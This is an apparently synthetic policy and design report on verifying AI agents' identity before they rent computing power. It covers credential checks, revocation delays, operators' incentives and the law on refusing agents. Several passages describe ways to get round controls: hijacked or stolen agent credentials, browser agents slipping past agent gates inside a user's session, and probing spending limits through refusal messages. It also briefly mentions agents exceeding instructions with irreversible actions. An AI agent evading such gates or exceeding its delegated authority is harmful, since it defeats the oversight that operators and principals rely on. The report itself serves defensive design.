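An operator that runs the check when a customer opens an account has time to examine documents and can use the result for months. But during those months the customer may switch to a different agent, or someone may steal the account's keys.

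A check at job launch comes just before the agent gets the chips. Kubernetes, software that many companies use to run programs on clusters of machines, already works similarly. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) describes how Kubernetes intercepts each request and runs it through a series of checks, including limits on resources, before the request can affect the cluster. The protocol would apply the same pattern to agents' actions, starting with an identity check, and extend it across organisations. Bank B could use Bank A's published public key to admit an agent from Bank A, without trusting Bank A's internal systems.

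For a control system, where any command might be dangerous, the operator can check every request. *aiAuthZ* (2026) puts this check in a gateway on a separate system from the agent's host. When the agent tries to use a tool, the gateway identifies the user the agent is working for, applies the rules and rate limits, records the decision, and only then allows or blocks the action. The agent has no credential to read or rewrite the rules, so an attacker who takes over the agent doesn't automatically take over the gateway.

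The check can also apply to traffic between machines. In mutual TLS, two programs present certificates to each other before they exchange data, so a server can refuse an unidentified program even if it is already inside the operator's network. However, as Otsuka and colleagues explain, mutual TLS identifies only the two ends of one connection. If the laboratory's agent sends a request through a gateway to a storage server, the storage server receives the gateway's certificate. It can identify the agent only if a separate signed token travels with the request.

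Operators can combine these positions. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agents that work across organisations, checks identity before the receiving organisation's agent processes a message, then checks policy each time that agent uses a tool. In a simulation without defences, an outside attacker with no credentials failed 20% of the time, when the receiving model happened to refuse. With the identity check, the attacker failed every time, as expected from a rule that refuses any request without a key. This result does not show how well the check works against attackers who have obtained a valid key.

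For the thousand-chip order, a thorough check at job launch and shorter checks while the job runs would probably be enough.

### One admission from start to finish

Suppose the laboratory's agent sends its order and credential to a gate when the job launches. The gate first checks the issuer's signature on the credential and has the agent sign a fresh random number.

The agent's signature should also cover every detail of the order and work only once. Web Bot Auth is a protocol for signing automated requests to websites. Its draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), allows a signature that names only the website. Anyone who sees such a signature can attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires, and the draft recommends a limit of 24 hours. This may be tolerable for reading web pages, but with a chip order, a thief could change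 the delivery account or the number of chips.

The gate then checks whether the issuer, Northern Credentials, is on its trust list, because a fraudster can set up an issuer in a few minutes and sign a technically valid credential in the laboratory's name.

The gate next checks expiry and revocation. The credential in the example expires on 31 January 2027, but the laboratory may have already revoked it. *Provable Authority* (2026) points out that a signature and an expiry date cannot rule this out, so the gate has to look up the credential's current status or rely on a recent signed copy of that status.

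The gate also checks whether the agent is authorized to place this order. The credential allows the agent to rent AI chips and spend up to $900,000, and the order costs $840,000, so it passes. Arbel and colleagues compare an order outside the permitted scope to a card payment above the cardholder's limit, which fails.

After that, the operator applies its own limits, which the laboratory cannot waive. A cloud company might limit new customers to 200 chips in their first month. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and established businesses, recommends caps, and a fresh confirmation before any unusual or irreversible action. These limits matter most when someone has hijacked an agent, because the hijacker may be able to use everything the principal allowed.

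If the order passes all these checks, the gate gives the agent a session token, a temporary pass that names the job and its limits, so the agent doesn't have to repeat the checks for every command. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026) suggests a stricter arrangement for changes to infrastructure, in which the agent can only propose a change. A separate program called a broker checks that the approval is valid, that nobody has revoked it, and that neither the rules nor the state of the system has changed since it was given. The broker then obtains a credential for that one action and carries it out. Suppose an agent gets approval to delete an empty machine, and an engineer then moves a hospital's database onto it. A broker that checks for such changes should stop the deletion.

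Finally, the gate writes a log entry with the credential, the order, the result of each check and the time. *Notarized Agents* (2026), a design for signed receipts of agents' actions, uses the time when a separate log recorded each receipt, because a compromised service can backdate its own timestamps. If the laboratory later cancels a stolen key, an investigator can use the separate log's times to tell which acts came before the cancellation.

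### What happens when a check fails

An agent can fail a check without being an impostor. Under *KedgeFlow* (2026), a design for controlling agents inside companies, missing evidence leads to a request for more, while a broken rule leads to refusal. In both cases, the agent gets no power to act in the meantime. The table applies this distinction to the chip order.

| Check | Example of failure | Reasonable response |
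|---|---|---|
| Signature | The agent can't sign the random number | Refuse |
| Issuer | The issuer isn't on the trust list | Ask for a credential from a listed issuer |
| Expiry | The credential expired yesterday | Ask for a new credential |
| Revocation | The laboratory has cancelled the credential | Refuse and alert the laboratory |
| Revocation | The status server doesn't answer | Offer reduced access or ask the agent to wait |
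| Authority | The order costs $950,000 | Ask the laboratory for human approval |
| Operator's limits | A new customer wants more than 200 chips | Offer 200 chips |
| Session token or log | The system can't create the token or the log entry | Stop the order and try again later |

A refusal should normally give a reason. Loosemore recommends this for people's agents, and Web Bot Auth lets a website reject an unsigned request while asking the sender to sign it. An operator may sometimes want to say less. For example, if the gate reports exactly which spending limit an order exceeded, the holder of a stolen credential can keep changing the order until it is within the limit.

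Human approval is useful when an agent is genuine but tries to do more than its credential allows. Otsuka and colleagues describe a standard called CIBA, which sends the request to the user's identity provider, the service that manages the user's login. The provider asks for approval on the user's phone and, once the user approves, issues a token to the agent. This works even if the user logged off hours ago. The prompt has to go to a contact that the principal registered earlier, because a hijacked agent would supply its own phone number.

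Otsuka and colleagues doubt that human approval can keep up with autonomous agents. A person who spends one minute on each prompt can handle 480 in an eight-hour day but probably won't read the last hundred carefully. Operators should therefore save human approval for rare and costly actions.

Reduced access might mean fewer chips, permission to read but not change settings, or a job with no internet connection. It is most useful when the status server is down. If the operator refuses everyone until the server recovers, an attacker can halt the operator's business by attacking the server. Admitting everyone instead would let an attacker take the server down to get a cancelled credential accepted. A cloud company could let small jobs continue during an outage but block all deletions made through its control system.

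### How long a cancelled agent can keep working

A cancelled credential may keep working for a while because checking takes time and operators save the results of earlier checks. In this illustrative example, the cloud company stores each credential's status for 10 minutes and issues session tokens that last 60 minutes.

The company checks the laboratory's credential at 12:00 and finds it valid. Seconds later, the laboratory discovers that someone has hijacked its agent and cancels the credential. The agent applies for access just before 12:10, and the gate uses the stored 12:00 result and issues a token that lasts until just before 13:10. The agent can therefore act for up to 70 minutes after the cancellation. At $2.50 per chip-hour, it could use about $2,900 of computing time on a thousand chips.

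The longest delay is the maximum age of the stored status plus the token's lifetime. With a live status check and five-minute tokens, it falls to about five minutes. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) considers tokens that last about that long as an alternative to checking revocation online. Both options take time, but the paper judges the delay of an online check acceptable in most cases. With five-minute tokens, a two-week job would need 4,032 renewals, which software can easily manage.

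In *Notarized Agents*, owners check receipts against a list of services' keys, which they can store for up to 24 hours. The paper calls this list a stopgap. If a gate stored credential status for 24 hours and issued 60-minute tokens, an agent could keep working for up to 25 hours after its credential was cancelled.

The time limit can vary by order. *Provable Authority* proposes setting the maximum age of each piece of evidence partly by the risk of the transaction, and rechecking the evidence at events such as a payment, a session renewal, a human approval or a change in the company's ownership. A cloud company could accept a ten-minute-old status for an order of one chip but require a live check for an order of a thousand.

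The 70-minute figure also assumes that the agent's work stops when its token expires, but it may not. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) explains that the token may already have been used to create another token or start a job that never checks the original again. If the cloud company checks the agent only at launch, the job could run for nearly two weeks even if the laboratory cancels the credential on the first day. The company has to link the job to the token and stop the job if the agent can't renew the token. The paper proposes treating every job and derived token as possibly active until there is evidence that it has ended.

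Sub-agents make revocation harder. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), from the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, describes revocation through chains of delegation as largely unsolved. Some tokens let an agent pass part of its authority to another agent without contacting the issuer, so the issuer may not know whom to notify of a cancellation. The foundation's Shared Signals Framework could notify connected services almost immediately. This would shorten the ten-minute wait for the stored status to update, if the cloud company subscribes to the messages and acts on them.

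A token's lifetime is also a poor measure of what a fast agent can do with it. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) models the number of unauthorised operations as growing with the agent's speed multiplied by the token's lifetime. In 70 minutes, an agent sending 100 requests per second can make 420,000 requests, while a person clicking once every ten seconds can make 420. If the token covers 1,000 operations instead of a set time, the fast agent has to renew it after ten seconds.

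The OpenID Foundation's paper also recommends this kind of limit, because it caps the number of operations even when the cancellation arrives late. The operator should still consider what each operation can do, since a limit of 1,000 gives good protection when the operations are file reads but very little when they delete machines.

### Delays and mistaken refusals

Arbel and colleagues expect each check against a registry to take about 100–300 milliseconds. They support this rough estimate with data on broadband delays rather than measurements of a working gate. Nobody would notice the delay when ordering two weeks of computing. If an agent sends 500 commands one after another, a registry check for each would add 50–150 seconds. Session tokens avoid most of this delay because the operator can check them on its own machines.

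Handling wrongful refusals could take a lot of staff time. Suppose a gate receives a million requests a day and wrongly refuses 0.1% of them, or 1,000 requests. The causes could be ordinary, such as a computer set to the wrong time, a company that has changed its name, or a new key that hasn't reached the gate yet. If an employee needs 15 minutes to deal with each case, the operator needs 250 hours of work a day, or about 31 people on eight-hour shifts.

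Most refused agents could then be innocent even if the gate stops every harmful one. Suppose 100 of the million requests come from agents the operator should refuse. If the gate catches all 100, it refuses about 1,100 requests in total, and about 91% of those refusals are mistakes. Employees who see so many mistaken refusals may get into the habit of overriding the gate, which helps an attacker who can tell a convincing story.

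Restricting the gate to high-value nodes reduces the problem considerably. If only 10,000 requests a day reach those nodes, the same error rate produces an average of 10 wrongful refusals a day, and employees have time to review each one. But if a large issuer's server fails, the gate may refuse all of that issuer's customers within minutes, including hospitals and power companies that need to use the control system.

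### What existing tools prove

Operators can build part of this on several existing systems for authenticating software, but those systems were designed for other purposes and prove different things.

Before SPIFFE gives a running program its certificate, it checks facts such as the account the program runs under and a fingerprint of its software package. Otsuka and colleagues say this prevents a rogue program on the same machine from getting another program's certificate just by requesting it. They also report that the payments company Block already uses SPIFFE in production. The certificate names a program within a "trust domain", which might cover one company's systems. An outside operator that has agreed to trust that domain can recognise its programs, but the name in the certificate need not match a company in any public register.

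OAuth lets a user give a program access to an online service without handing over a password. In its on-behalf-of version, an agent presents its own credential and the user's token, and receives a new token that identifies the user and the agent separately, so the service can tell that an agent is acting and on whose behalf. But an account name may mean little outside the system that issued it, and there is no production-ready way to trace authority when one agent passes work to a second, which passes it to a third.

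AWS IAM Credential Broker, a new service, uses OAuth to connect agents to outside systems. @IT's *アプリごとの「OAuth再実装」は不要に AWSが外部認証を統合する新機能「AWS IAM Credential Broker」が登場* reports that the service, in public preview since 29 November 2026, asks the user for approval once and then renews the agent's tokens in the background. The agent can use only the permissions the user already has. Automatic renewal is convenient for long tasks, but the agent may still be working hours after anyone last considered the approval.

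With Web Bot Auth, an agent publishes its public key at a web address and signs its requests to websites. The website fetches the key and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, someone with a key from that address signed the request. Meunier and Major write that a valid signature "says nothing about who operates the Agent". Signing is voluntary, and an agent can abandon its address and start again with another. The protocol is meant to help an honest agent show that it is the same visitor as before.

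An address on a well-known company's website is better evidence, but it usually identifies the firm that provides the agent, not the agent's user. Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* notes that Web Bot Auth doesn't establish whether the user authorised a particular action. For the chip order, the cloud company might learn which firm hosts the agent without learning that the laboratory sent it.

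Microsoft Entra Agent ID comes closer to naming someone accountable. Microsoft requires at least one sponsor for each agent identity, and its *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints* describes sponsors as the business owners accountable for an agent's purpose, lifecycle and access reviews. However, a sponsor may be an employee, and accountability within a company is different from legal liability to outsiders. The agent's record can also list a verified publisher, but Microsoft defines this as the organisation that built the agent, which may not be the one that uses it.

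Each token also includes the number of a "tenant", one organisation's separate area in Microsoft's identity system, and Microsoft states that agent identities cannot access resources outside their assigned tenant. The credentials are therefore not as portable as a general access gate would need.

In December 2026, Amazon's cloud company AWS presented new identity tools for agents. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reports that the IAM for Agents service will give every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity. Inside IT's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen* adds that agents would no longer need to borrow a human employee's permissions. Biometric Update describes a preview that can distinguish between agents with the same permissions and record each one's actions. The preview works with two AWS services and lets agents identify themselves to outside services with SPIFFE-compatible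 tokens or certificates.

Outside services could already receive signed tokens from programs on AWS. AWS (2026) describes these tokens as short-lived, with limits on where programs can use them, and Wiz's *Top AWS re:Invent Announcements for Security Teams in 2025* (2025) says they include the customer's AWS organisation number. An outside operator could recognise that number if it appeared again, but would generally have to ask AWS or the customer which company it belonged to.

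| Tool | What a valid check proves | Does it name a legally responsible person to an outside operator? |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE | A particular program is running in a known domain | No |
| OAuth delegation | An agent has permission to act for an account | Only if the account's provider has checked the user and shares the name |
| Web Bot Auth | The sender has a key published at a web address | No, although the address may point to the agent's provider |
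| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | An agent belongs to an organisation's tenant | No, and the agent can't use its identity outside the tenant |
| AWS preview | A particular AWS program or agent made the request | No, although AWS may be able to match it to a customer |

None of these tools alone identifies a legally responsible person to an outside operator. A cloud company could combine them with a credential from an issuer that has checked the laboratory. SPIFFE would identify the running program, the issuer's credential would identify the laboratory, and an OAuth token or signed mandate would show what the program may do. The parts would have to refer to one another. Otherwise, an attacker could present the laboratory's genuine credential alongside a genuine certificate for an unrelated program.

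The operator may not need to see a person's name when it checks a credential. Arbel and colleagues compare their scheme to card payments, in which a shop checks the card while the bank keeps the link to the cardholder private unless a court orders disclosure. A customer number from AWS could work similarly if AWS checked its customers thoroughly and agreed to identify them when the law required it. The outside operator would then depend on AWS both to check customers and to identify them.

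### Agents inside a person's session

All these checks depend on the agent identifying itself as an agent. Suppose an employee of the laboratory logs in to the cloud company's website and asks an AI agent in the browser to arrange some computing power. The agent compares prices, fills in the form and clicks the order button. The cloud company receives a request from the employee's logged-in account, on the employee's usual computer, and has no obvious reason to send it to the gate for agents. The agent can therefore bypass the gate without anyone forging anything, and the employee may not know that the gate exists.

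Loosemore describes the same problem for public services and businesses. An agent that operates a person's browser or phone app can send the same account details and device signals as the person. Software that monitors for unusual behaviour can sometimes detect automation, but it can't reliably show whether the customer gave permission. Biometric Update reports that a product from the fraud-prevention company Seon recognises 17 named agents and can identify agents that don't declare themselves. The report gives no error rate, and an attacker could write an agent that is new to all such products.

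Records can fail to distinguish agents from people even when an organisation has registered its agents. Microsoft allows some agents to have user accounts. According to Microsoft, the activity logs of Microsoft Graph, the interface to data in its cloud services, record requests from those accounts as coming from users. An investigator has to compare the requests with a separate sign-in log to find out whether a person or an agent made them.

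Loosemore proposes controlling the action, whoever performs it. A successful login shows that someone controls the account, but not that a human clicked the button. He recommends spending caps, a fresh confirmation before important actions, receipts and ways to undo a mistake. The cloud company could ask the employee to touch a physical security key before it releases a thousand chips. A confirmation in a phone app would be weaker, since an agent may be able to operate the app too.

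The cloud company could also require a credential from everyone who places a large order. That would close the gap for those orders, but people would have to go through a check designed for agents, which Arbel and colleagues want to avoid. For smaller orders, the company still has the account holder's name and can bill the laboratory, but it won't know that an agent placed the order. If a criminal opened the account under a false name, the company also won't know who is responsible.

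## Why operators would refuse unidentified agents, and what the law says

A cloud company that can check credentials may still prefer not to, because an agent it turns away can buy from a competitor. The decision depends on how much the company earns from an order and how much it would lose if the agent caused harm.

### The operator's choice

Let *m* be the operator's margin, the profit it makes on an order if nothing goes wrong. Let *p* be the chance that the agent causes harm, and *L* the loss the operator itself would then bear. An operator that cares only about money admits an unidentified agent when *m* is greater than *p* × *L*, its expected loss.

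Suppose an order earns $50, the chance of harm is 1 in 10,000, and harm would cost the operator $200,000 in unpaid bills, repairs and lost customers. The expected loss is $20, so the operator admits the agent and gains $30 on average. If a statute then makes the operator jointly liable, victims can claim from it as well as from the principal, and *L* might rise to $1 million. The expected loss would then be $100, so the operator would refuse the agent, as it would for any *L* above $500,000.

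*L* leaves out losses that fall on other people. If the agent also does $5 million of damage to a hospital, and the hospital can't recover any of it from the operator, the total expected harm is $520. That is more than ten times the margin, but the operator bears only $20 of it, so it still admits the agent.

The operator can also ask for a credential before it decides. A credential is worth money because it names someone who may have to pay. If the operator expects to recover 80% of a $200,000 loss from an identified principal, its expected loss falls from $20 to $4 and its average gain rises from $30 to $46. Ignoring the cost of the check, it would earn more by demanding credentials unless more than about 35% of its customers left.

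The operator loses more profit by refusing a larger order. If a tenth of the $840,000 for the thousand chips is profit, *m* is $84,000. Even with an *L* of $1 million, the operator would refuse an unidentified agent only if it thought the chance of harm was above 8.4%. At a chance of 1 in 1,000, *L* would have to exceed $84 million for the operator to refuse. A fixed liability large enough to stop a $50 order therefore has almost no effect on the orders that matter most, unless the operator thinks large orders are also far more dangerous.

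### The case for leaving it to operators

Brin argues for voluntary refusal largely because it is faster than regulation. A business can refuse an unverified AI immediately. In the WIRED essay, he pointed out that a regulation needs political attention and broad agreement before anyone can enact it, and that human institutions then put it into practice at their own pace.

Brin did not explain why the first businesses to refuse would accept the lost business, but a selection effect might help them. Suppose operators receive 10,000 orders a day from unidentified agents, one of which leads to harm. Honest principals then start to obtain credentials, while whoever is behind the harmful order does not. When unidentified orders fall to 4,000 a day, the chance that any one of them leads to harm is 1 in 4,000, and the expected loss per order is $50, equal to the margin. If the number falls further,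 every operator with these figures will refuse unidentified agents, even without a change in the law.

It is hard to get principals to obtain credentials for the first 6,000 orders while most operators don't ask for them. A very large cloud company could start the process by asking. A smaller one could offer a discount, since identification is worth $16 per order to it in the example. Without such a push, the process may never begin, and Brin's essay gives no evidence that it would.

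Arbel and colleagues rely on a different motive. They expect sellers of computing power to prefer customers they can sue, as described in the account of the A-corp. They think this preference will be strongest in loans, service contracts and other dealings where one side performs first and must wait for the other. Companies would also build up reputations and hold different amounts of capital, so a seller could refuse a customer that looked unable to pay for the damage it might do.

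A cloud company that bills at the end of the month seems likely to refuse unidentified agents. After two weeks it is owed $840,000 and needs to know who owes it. A name also helps in court, because the person or company behind an agent can't easily blame the software. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 decision in which a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. But payment in advance removes most of the company's reason to ask for a name, and a well-funded criminal will agree to pay that way.

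### Where voluntary refusal fails

Arbel and colleagues give four reasons why they think voluntary adoption won't be enough.

People are often harmed by agents they never chose to deal with. Arbel and colleagues mention a pedestrian struck by an AI-operated vehicle, a neighbour whose property a drone damages, and the victim of a deepfake. None of them could have asked for a credential. Neither could the hospital in the earlier example, although the cloud company that rented out the chips could have. For high-value nodes, this is the strongest of the four reasons, because the worst harm would mostly fall on people outside the sale, so the operator would not take it into account.

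An agent could also lie to avoid accountability, by presenting a forged credential or falsely claiming to belong to a company. Developers could train their models to identify themselves, but Arbel and colleagues point out that some developers won't and that users can remove such training. They cite a version of a publicly released OpenAI model from which other people had stripped most of the safeguards. Deception is a weaker argument for a legal mandate than it first appears. A signature check catches a made-up credential whether or not the law requires the check, and an agent posing as a human customer can evade a compulsory check as easily as a voluntary one. The law mainly adds a punishment for the fraud, which deters only people whom investigators can find.

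Some businesses prefer not to know who their customers are because they are part of the wrongdoing. Arbel and colleagues cite Silk Road (an anonymous online market for illegal goods), money launderers, and platforms that host AI-generated content without asking questions. When buyer and seller both want secrecy, neither will ask for a credential, and the seller may charge extra for anonymity.

Other businesses have no bad intentions but would rather not check who their customers are. Checking takes time and technical work, and it drives away customers who won't identify themselves. A business that hasn't checked can also claim that it didn't know. Arbel and colleagues say such a business "cannot be blamed", which is too strong for criminal law. US courts can treat someone as knowing about a crime if they strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided confirming it. But a cloud company with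 10,000 ordinary orders has no strong suspicion about any one of them, and failing to ask customers for identification is a breach only if the law already requires it.

### A duty on both sides of the sale

Arbel and colleagues propose the mandate described earlier, which places duties on agents and on the businesses that deal with them. They compare the businesses' duty to check credentials with identity checks by banks, hotels and notaries. A duty on agents alone would be hard to enforce against an agent that nobody can trace, but if only businesses had a duty, honest agents would need a credential that no one had to issue.

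They suggest joint liability for businesses that don't check credentials, exclusion of unregistered agents from the legitimate financial system, and civil and criminal penalties for presenting false credentials. Joint liability fits the problem well because it adds other people's losses to *L*. It applies only to businesses that don't check, so an operator that checks the laboratory's credential keeps its *L* at $200,000 and can go on selling. The table shows how joint liability would affect the $50 order in several situations.

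| Situation | Margin | Loss the operator expects to bear if harm occurs | Expected loss per order | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No joint liability | $50 | $200,000 | $20 | Admit |
| Joint liability, always enforced | $50 | $1,000,000 | $100 | Refuse |
| Victims can trace the harm to the operator in one case in five | $50 | $360,000 | $36 | Admit |
| The operator has only $100,000 to lose | $50 | $100,000 | $10 | Admit |
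| The customer pays $150 extra for anonymity | $200 | $1,000,000 | $100 | Admit |

The third row assumes that the operator always suffers its own $200,000 loss but pays the other $800,000 only when someone traces the harm. Relying on tracing is a serious weakness, because agents are hard to trace without a credential. The fourth row shows a familiar problem in liability law, which is that a court can't collect $1 million from a company that has $100,000. A small reseller of computing power might therefore keep admitting anonymous agents after its larger competitors had stopped. A legislature could require operators of high-value nodes to hold insurance or a minimum amount of capital, and insurers would then have their own reasons to insist on the credential check.

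Inspections would avoid the tracing problem. If a regulator audits one order in a hundred and fines the operator $10,000 for each missing check, every unchecked order costs the operator another $100 on average, whether or not any agent causes harm. The regulator would need enough staff to carry out the audits, and the fine would still have to rise with the size of the order.

Strict liability makes someone pay for harm even if they took reasonable care. Blycha and colleagues think that imposing it on everyone who deploys an agent, without giving them a practical way to limit and insure the risk, would hold back the use of agents. The joint liability that Arbel and colleagues propose is milder for operators because they can avoid it by checking an agent's credential. How well this works would depend heavily on what counts as an adequate check. A badly written rule could protect an operator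 that verified a signature from an issuer it had good reason to distrust.

Large cloud companies that let customers pay later and worry about their reputations may refuse unidentified agents without being required to. A legal requirement is more useful against operators that take payment in advance, have few assets or earn more from customers who want to stay anonymous.

### Directors' duties

Blycha and colleagues argue that organisations should admit only registered agents, and connect this to company directors' existing duties. If they are right, an operator's board might have to require credentials even without a new statute.

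Blycha and colleagues begin their account of these duties with foreseeability. Courts generally ask whether someone could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, not the exact way it happened. Reports of agents that exceeded their instructions and took irreversible actions are now public, so a company that deploys an agent ought to know about the risk. It can't defend itself by saying nobody could have predicted what this particular agent would do. Courts also weigh the burden of a precaution against the seriousness of the harm. Blycha and colleagues conclude that a responsible director could not approve an agent's deployment without limits on its authority and a way to revoke it. They add that directors must stay informed, including about agents that employees use without permission.

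The reasoning is persuasive for a company's own agents, but it applies less directly to a cloud company that rents chips to someone else's agent. Directors generally owe their duties to the company, so they have to consider only the company's own loss. A board that compares a $20 expected loss with a $50 margin has a defensible reason to admit unidentified agents, even if the hospital's losses would be enormous.

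The duty to be informed is probably more important here. Australian law protects directors who make an informed business judgment, and a board that has never considered who uses its chips would find it hard to claim that protection. Regulators can also act against the company. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2022 case in which an Australian court held that a financial advice firm had broken the law by managing a known cyber risk inadequately. Directors therefore have good reason to discuss unidentified agents, record their decision and set limits for the most dangerous systems. They don't yet have a clear duty to refuse every unregistered agent, and such a duty wouldn't be sensible until principals have a widely accepted registry to join.

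A pending case may change what courts expect. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents and models, including the July attack on Hugging Face. Blycha and colleagues report that the state accuses OpenAI of developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and of misleading the public about safety. Although the claim concerns a developer's care over its own systems, a ruling for California would give victims' lawyers a standard of care to cite when suing an operator that had let in an unknown agent. Boards would then have to raise their estimate of *L*.

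### Werbach's rewards for registration

Werbach proposes several levels of registration, with a surety bond at the highest, and would encourage principals to register by offering them legal protection. A principal would register if the protection was worth more than the cost. For example, a firm that valued the protection at $500 a year would pay a $200 fee, but a criminal who never expected to appear in court would place no value on the protection.

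That difference could start the selection effect that voluntary refusal depends on. If honest principals register to get the protection, the agents that remain unregistered will be more dangerous on average, so operators will have a stronger reason to refuse them. If the protection is a limit on damages, however, victims whose losses exceed the limit will go partly uncompensated. A legislature would have to decide how much compensation to give up for wider registration.

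### Refusal under contract and computer-misuse law

An operator usually needs no special permission to refuse an agent. It can set terms of use, close an account that breaks them, and block requests. In September 2026, Amazon blocked Muse, an AI assistant from Meta that could shop for its users. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon did so after Meta declined to remove it from Muse's service. Users saw a message that an unauthorised AI agent was breaking the conditions they had accepted. Amazon also complained that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse could not see passwords or payment methods.

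Amazon could block Muse because it could recognise the agent. It is harder to get a court's help against an agent that keeps coming back, as Amazon found in its dispute with Perplexity, an AI search company. Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with an optional AI assistant that can find and buy products for its user. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a commentary on the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray, says Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use Amazon's store. Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

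Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over the AI agent in its Comet browser, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Wins Preliminary Injunction Against Perplexity’s Comet* quotes her finding that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". On that view, a customer's permission is not enough if the operator has refused the agent access. The order never took effect because Perplexity appealed and the courts suspended it (Ballard Spahr, 2026).

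On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, cancelled the injunction. The court relied on the fact that the user's own browser sends the requests to Amazon. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots from Comet's assistant and reply with instructions on what to do next. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, which the judges read as meaning a person. They treated the assistant as a tool and the user as the person who had accessed Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win its claim against Perplexity. They also worried that a broader reading could make users criminally liable for browsing with an AI assistant.

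The state-law claim failed for the same reason. California's statute is broader than the federal one. But the judges still asked who had accessed the computers or caused the access, according to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog. The digital rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, called the outcome legally and technically right.

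Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August ruling (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the court left it in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint, which Constantin describes as relying on contract law instead of hacking law, and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. In the latest ruling, at the start of December, a federal judge in California removed parts of the amended complaint but let Amazon continue with its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads, which it still has to prove (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

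The August ruling does not require operators to admit agents. In a footnote, the judges said Amazon could still enforce restrictions through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray compare the case with LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ, which collected data from LinkedIn's public pages. The Ninth Circuit found that collecting public data was not unauthorised access under the CFAA. A lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban on hiQ's conduct.

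For the thousand-chip order, the result may depend on where the agent runs. If an assistant in an employee's browser places the order, then under the August reasoning the employee is the one using the cloud company's computers. The cloud company can enforce its contract with the laboratory but probably has no CFAA claim against the assistant's developer. If the agent runs on a server and contacts the cloud company directly, Ropes & Gray thinks a court might decide differently. The appeals judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," and left open how the law would treat more autonomous systems.

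An access gate would probably strengthen the operator's legal position. Ropes & Gray think the CFAA gives the most protection to data behind technical barriers, such as a login. An agent that used a stolen credential to get through a gate would look much more like an intruder than an assistant working in a customer's own account would. The operator would still have to prove the other parts of a CFAA claim, including at least $5,000 of losses within a year (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). It would also have to identify a defendant. Amazon knew it was dealing with Perplexity and Meta, but a cloud company that has admitted an anonymous agent may have good contract and CFAA claims and nobody to sue.

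### Limits on the right to refuse

Competition law can limit a powerful operator's freedom to refuse agents. In the United States, even a monopolist is generally free to choose its customers, with narrow exceptions. European Union law is stricter with dominant companies. In a 2025 case about Google's Android Auto, the EU's Court of Justice held that such a company may abuse its position by refusing to let another firm's app work with its platform. The court accepted that a refusal could be justified if access would endanger the platform's security or integrity. A dominant cloud company could defend a credential requirement on that ground, but its defence would be weak if it exempted its own agents or rejected credentials from reliable issuers that its competitors used.

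Security and commercial motives can mix, as they did in Amazon's complaints about Muse. Its objection about stored login details concerns security. It also objected that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages, which is mostly a commercial concern. An operator that wants to refuse agents on security grounds should say in advance which credentials it accepts and why.

Refusing agents jointly is legally riskier than one company setting its own policy, because competition law is generally stricter about agreements between competitors. If the largest cloud companies agreed on a list of trusted credential issuers and all refused agents with credentials from other issuers, an excluded issuer might sue them or complain to a regulator. Having an independent body manage the list under published admission criteria would reduce that risk.

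Discrimination law protects the people behind agents. A US federal statute forbids racial discrimination in making contracts. Britain's Equality Act covers services to the public and includes nationality in its definition of race. A cloud company that rejected every credential from one country could face a claim of indirect discrimination from individual customers and would have to justify the rule. Evidence that the country's issuers did not check their applicants would be a better justification than a general suspicion of its residents.

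### Duties to check, and NIST's work

Operators have no known general duty to check the identity of AI agents. The closest existing and proposed duties are the know-your-customer rules for banks and cloud companies, which concern the customer who opens the account. A legislature that wanted to require checks on agents would have to specify which credentials were acceptable. That would be difficult at present in the five countries whose digital identity frameworks Blycha and colleagues examined, because none of the frameworks in force covers agents.

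The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun work that could help to fill this gap. In February 2026 it published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. NIST asked for comments on how organisations should identify their agents, control what they may do and keep records that link the agents' actions to someone responsible. It also proposed a project to try out existing standards, such as OAuth and SPIFFE, for these purposes.

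The concept paper is a consultation and does not require operators to refuse anyone. Such standards can still gain legal weight later, because a court deciding whether an operator took reasonable care may look at what published guidance recommended, and a large customer can write the guidance into its contracts.

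## Comparison with customer identification in banking and cloud computing

US banks have had to identify new customers under detailed federal rules since 2003, so banking offers far more evidence about compulsory identity checks than any scheme for AI agents does. But these checks identify the account holder. If a laboratory let an AI agent make payments from its bank account, the bank would have to know who the laboratory was, but not which agent had made a payment.

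### How a bank identifies a customer

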